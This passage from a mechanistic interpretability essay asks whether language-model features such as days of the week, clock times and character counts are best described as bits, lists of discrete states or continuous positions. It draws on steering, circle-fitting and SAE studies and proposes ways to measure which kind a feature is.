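| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

A threshold at 1.5 would count strengths of 2 and 4 both as on, although they lead to very different predictions. The third token's probability follows an S-shaped curve, but its logit rises in equal steps, so an S-shaped curve in the output probabilities is not evidence of a threshold inside the network. Steering shows that the network responds to strength, but not that it normally uses the whole range, because steering can push activations beyond any strength that real text produces.

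Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a graded feature for time of day in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different clock hours, and recorded the activation at the day's token. Along the direction in which these activations varied most, 99% of the variance was between hours. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the difference between late and early times. Moving it one way made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier, and moving it the other way made it 1.1 hours later. A binary feature for "early" or "late" could not represent changes that small.

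### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave the first clear example of a feature that needs two dimensions. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the activations reconstructed from one group, and the months did the same for another group.

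To test whether the models use these circles, Engels and colleagues posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, although it has the circles too. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they fitted a circle to the activations at the first day's token, moved the point to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector.

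The circle found through SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted with knowledge of the days of the week. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening on it left the original answer's logit 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. So an unsupervised method can find such a feature, provided the analyst looks at groups of latents.

A threshold along any direction in the circle's plane draws a straight line, with some days on each side. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so it can pass through only two of the seven gaps between neighbouring days. To tell all the days apart, every gap needs a line through it. Three lines cover at most six gaps, so at least four are needed, although three freely chosen bits would have eight patterns. Four lines are enough:

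| Day | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday to Thursday | Wednesday to Friday | Thursday to Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sunday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these bits is a natural unit. A line can divide the seven days into two groups in 21 ways, and if the days are evenly spaced around the circle, rotating it by one day turns each division into another that is just as good. The most informative division, three days against four, gives 0.99 of the 2.81 bits needed to specify the day.

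An analyst could instead draw seven lines, each separating one day from the other six. The resulting bits have obvious names, but exactly one is on at a time, so together they encode one variable with seven values. They also don't preserve the order of the days, because Monday's pattern differs from Tuesday's as much as from Thursday's.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

A model's predictions reflect the order of the days. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and another through the average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured the distances between activations in straight lines. For people's ages, which lie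 on an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. Steering along the activation curve for days moved probability through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days.

These results suggest that a day is a position on a continuous ring, but Gupta and colleagues disagree. When they moved the activation around the ring in equal increments at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, forming seven plateaus. At layer 28 the change was smoother. They argue that this layer is so close to the output that a change in the activation passes almost directly into the logits, so a smooth response there doesn't show that the network treats the points between days as meaningful.

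Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a day's activation towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours.

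When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days rather than falling in the gap between them, and it moved towards the centre of the circle. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

In excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day typically lay 0.65 radii of the ring from that day's average, and the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is equal in all directions, neighbouring days are about 2.0 standard deviations apart, which is borderline for two peaks. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removed whatever the preceding text adds equally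 to every day. The typical distance from a day's average fell to 0.23 radii, so neighbouring days were about 5.5 standard deviations apart.

This is good evidence for seven states, but they would be hard to find without labels, because the correction requires knowing which tokens are days and what to replace them with. Gupta and colleagues add that the logits of the day names account for part of the seven-step pattern, and that it is unclear how reliably a flat response marks a real state. Days are also already separate values, so the same tests might give a different result for colour.

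### A circle that the arithmetic does not use

Activations can contain a circle that later layers don't use to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and concluded that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

To test this, they located the part of the activation that holds the sum and copied it from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, even though both mean September. The sum forms around layer 18, but they could not reliably detect a circle of months representing the answer until layers 22 to 25.

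This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the represented day at the day's token, before the model did the addition. The circle can encode which day the question is about even if the model uses other features for the addition.

Those other features repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a feature with period 2 has two values, one for odd numbers and one for even ones, so a single threshold describes it correctly. A feature with period 5 has five values and needs at least three cuts, by the same argument about gaps as for the days. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in these calculations, with separate groups for different periods. A network can therefore use two-valued and many-valued features together in one calculation.

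### Counting characters along a curve

A character count can take far more values than the day of the week. When a document has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends from tokens alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

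Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. In one dimension, 150 positions would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range of strengths. A curve also lets the network rotate one count until it lines up with another, which is how some of its attention components detect that the current count is approaching the line width.

Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Most counts activate two features, whose relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. If only neighbouring features overlap, binarising all ten leaves at most 19 patterns for 150 counts, or about eight characters per pattern. This lost precision can matter because one character can decide whether a word fits, but the practical loss may be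 smaller, since even probes trained on the full activations had a typical error of five characters after the second layer.

To check that the model uses this curve, the team took a 42-character line with no room for the next word, "aluminum". Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

The last step does involve a threshold. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat cut can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the cut ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time. But it applies to the two quantities together rather than to each one separately. Suppose seven characters remain and the next word has either five letters or nine. If the network had already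 thresholded both quantities at ten, the two words would have the same value, and the network could not separate the one that fits from the one that doesn't.

SAEs often cover a curve with many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this from the case where a small group of latents spans the whole curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the first case with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents, each active on part of a circle. If those latents were binary and divided the circle into equal arcs, the average squared error would be 19%, 5% and 0.6% of the squared radius. Adding latents always reduces the error, so the data don't determine a correct number of states.

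### Dividing activation space into regions

For features with several separate values, an analyst can divide activation space into many regions instead of making two-way cuts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) does this in a single pass through the data. The method subtracts the overall average from each activation vector, scales the result to length 1, and compares it with a list of stored examples. If the nearest example is close enough, the vector joins that example's region. Otherwise, the vector becomes a new example. Each activation vector is assigned to exactly one region.

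Knowing only the region is often enough to recognise a labelled concept. In Gemma 2 2B, classifiers given only the region kept about 97% of the accuracy of classifiers given the full activation vector. On AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, the best region for each concept scored 0.881, where guessing gives 0.5. A standard SAE baseline scored 0.755, and one that also used labels to choose its latents scored 0.911. The AxBench result is weaker evidence for discrete regions, because the test used the direction of the region's example, not whether a token fell inside the region.

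A partition, like a threshold, always produces groups, but the number of regions depends on how close activations must be to share one. For the same layer, a loose limit gave 83 regions and a strict one gave 5,129. The order of the data also matters. When Rumbelow shuffled it, the 20% of regions predicted to be most stable had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% predicted to be least stable.

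Partitions are also inefficient for features that combine freely. Ten independent on/off features have 1,024 combinations, so they need either ten bits or 1,024 regions. Partitions are more efficient than bits for the days of the week, because two days rarely apply to the same token and seven regions describe them all.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine regions with continuous variation. They describe an activation vector x in region k as

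x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions specific to that region, and z gives the position along them. They fitted models with about 1,000 to 32,000 regions to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region covers the word "National", and its directions reflect how the word is used. Another covers films, with directions that separate genres.

Steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE latents in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high. The regions are therefore useful for changing a model's behaviour, but they come from a mixture of normal distributions, so their boundaries may not be real. Shafran and colleagues also found that several neighbouring regions often share a broad concept such as emotion.

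### When no single list of features fits

The circles found by Engels and colleagues contradict the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. But they still treat an activation vector as a sum of features, each with its own small subspace. A more radical objection is that there may be no single correct sum, because different parts of a network can break the same activation into different features.

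Suppose, for example, that the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). One circuit might look up facts about Tuesday by reading along Tuesday's direction, while another might calculate dates from the two coordinates. The activation for Tuesday can be fully described either as 1 times the Tuesday vector, or as 0.62 times the first coordinate's vector plus 0.78 times the second's. A dictionary that included both descriptions at full strength would add up to twice the activation. Halving all the strengths would correct the total, but they would no longer match what either circuit reads.

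One reply to the first objection is to mix descriptions, using a bit for a feature that is on or off, a list of values for one with several states, and a continuous position for one that varies by degrees. The sentences about times and days support this. In their activations, 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane that contains the days, so the same vector holds a seven-valued day and a graded hour almost independently. The sentences about flights combine a choice between separate days with a graded level of certainty. Using only bits would lose the hour and the certainty, while using only continuous positions would give meaning to points between days that seem to have none.

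A mixed description, which assigns a type to each feature, only partly answers the more radical objection. If some circuits use the days and others use the coordinates, it gives no basis for choosing between them. An analyst would have to say which circuit the description is for, because the same activation could be many-valued for one circuit and continuous for another.

### Measuring which kind a feature is

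The first thing to measure is how many dimensions the feature needs, and Engels and colleagues use two indices for this. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two perpendicular axes, over all rotations of the plane. If it is close to zero, the feature is two independent features. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any straight line. It is high if the plane contains two features that are rarely active together. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, no line passes through more than two of them, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 29%. In their scoring, a feature with a high separability index and a low mixture index is a candidate for needing both dimensions. These indices describe only the distribution of the points and cannot show how the network uses the feature.

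To test whether the feature has states, the analyst can move the activation in small steps between naturally occurring values and measure the response in a later layer. The analyst should make these changes in an early layer and should not use an output probability as the response, since probabilities can produce an S-shaped curve by themselves. The analyst also needs to check where activations from real text fall along this path.

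| Response to equal steps | Activations from real text | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, one jump, then flat | Two groups | One bit |
| Flat near zero, then a steady rise | A group near zero and a spread above it | A bit for on or off, plus a strength |
| Several flat stretches | One group at each | A list of values |
| A steady change throughout | Spread along the whole path | A continuous position |

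Two-level replacement, extended to more levels, is less useful for telling the last two cases apart. If the output is proportional to the activation and the loss is squared error, replacing each activation with the average for its day gives a score of 1 when the activations lie at exactly seven points. If they are spread evenly around the ring, dividing it into seven equal arcs and replacing each activation with its arc's average still gives 0.93. Stepping between the days tells the two cases apart much more clearly, because the ring has no flat stretches.

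The distribution of a neuron's activations and the response of later layers can disagree. For example, the activations may be evenly spread while the response changes sharply at a threshold. In that case, the response shows how the network uses the feature, and the distribution shows how often real text puts the activation near the threshold.
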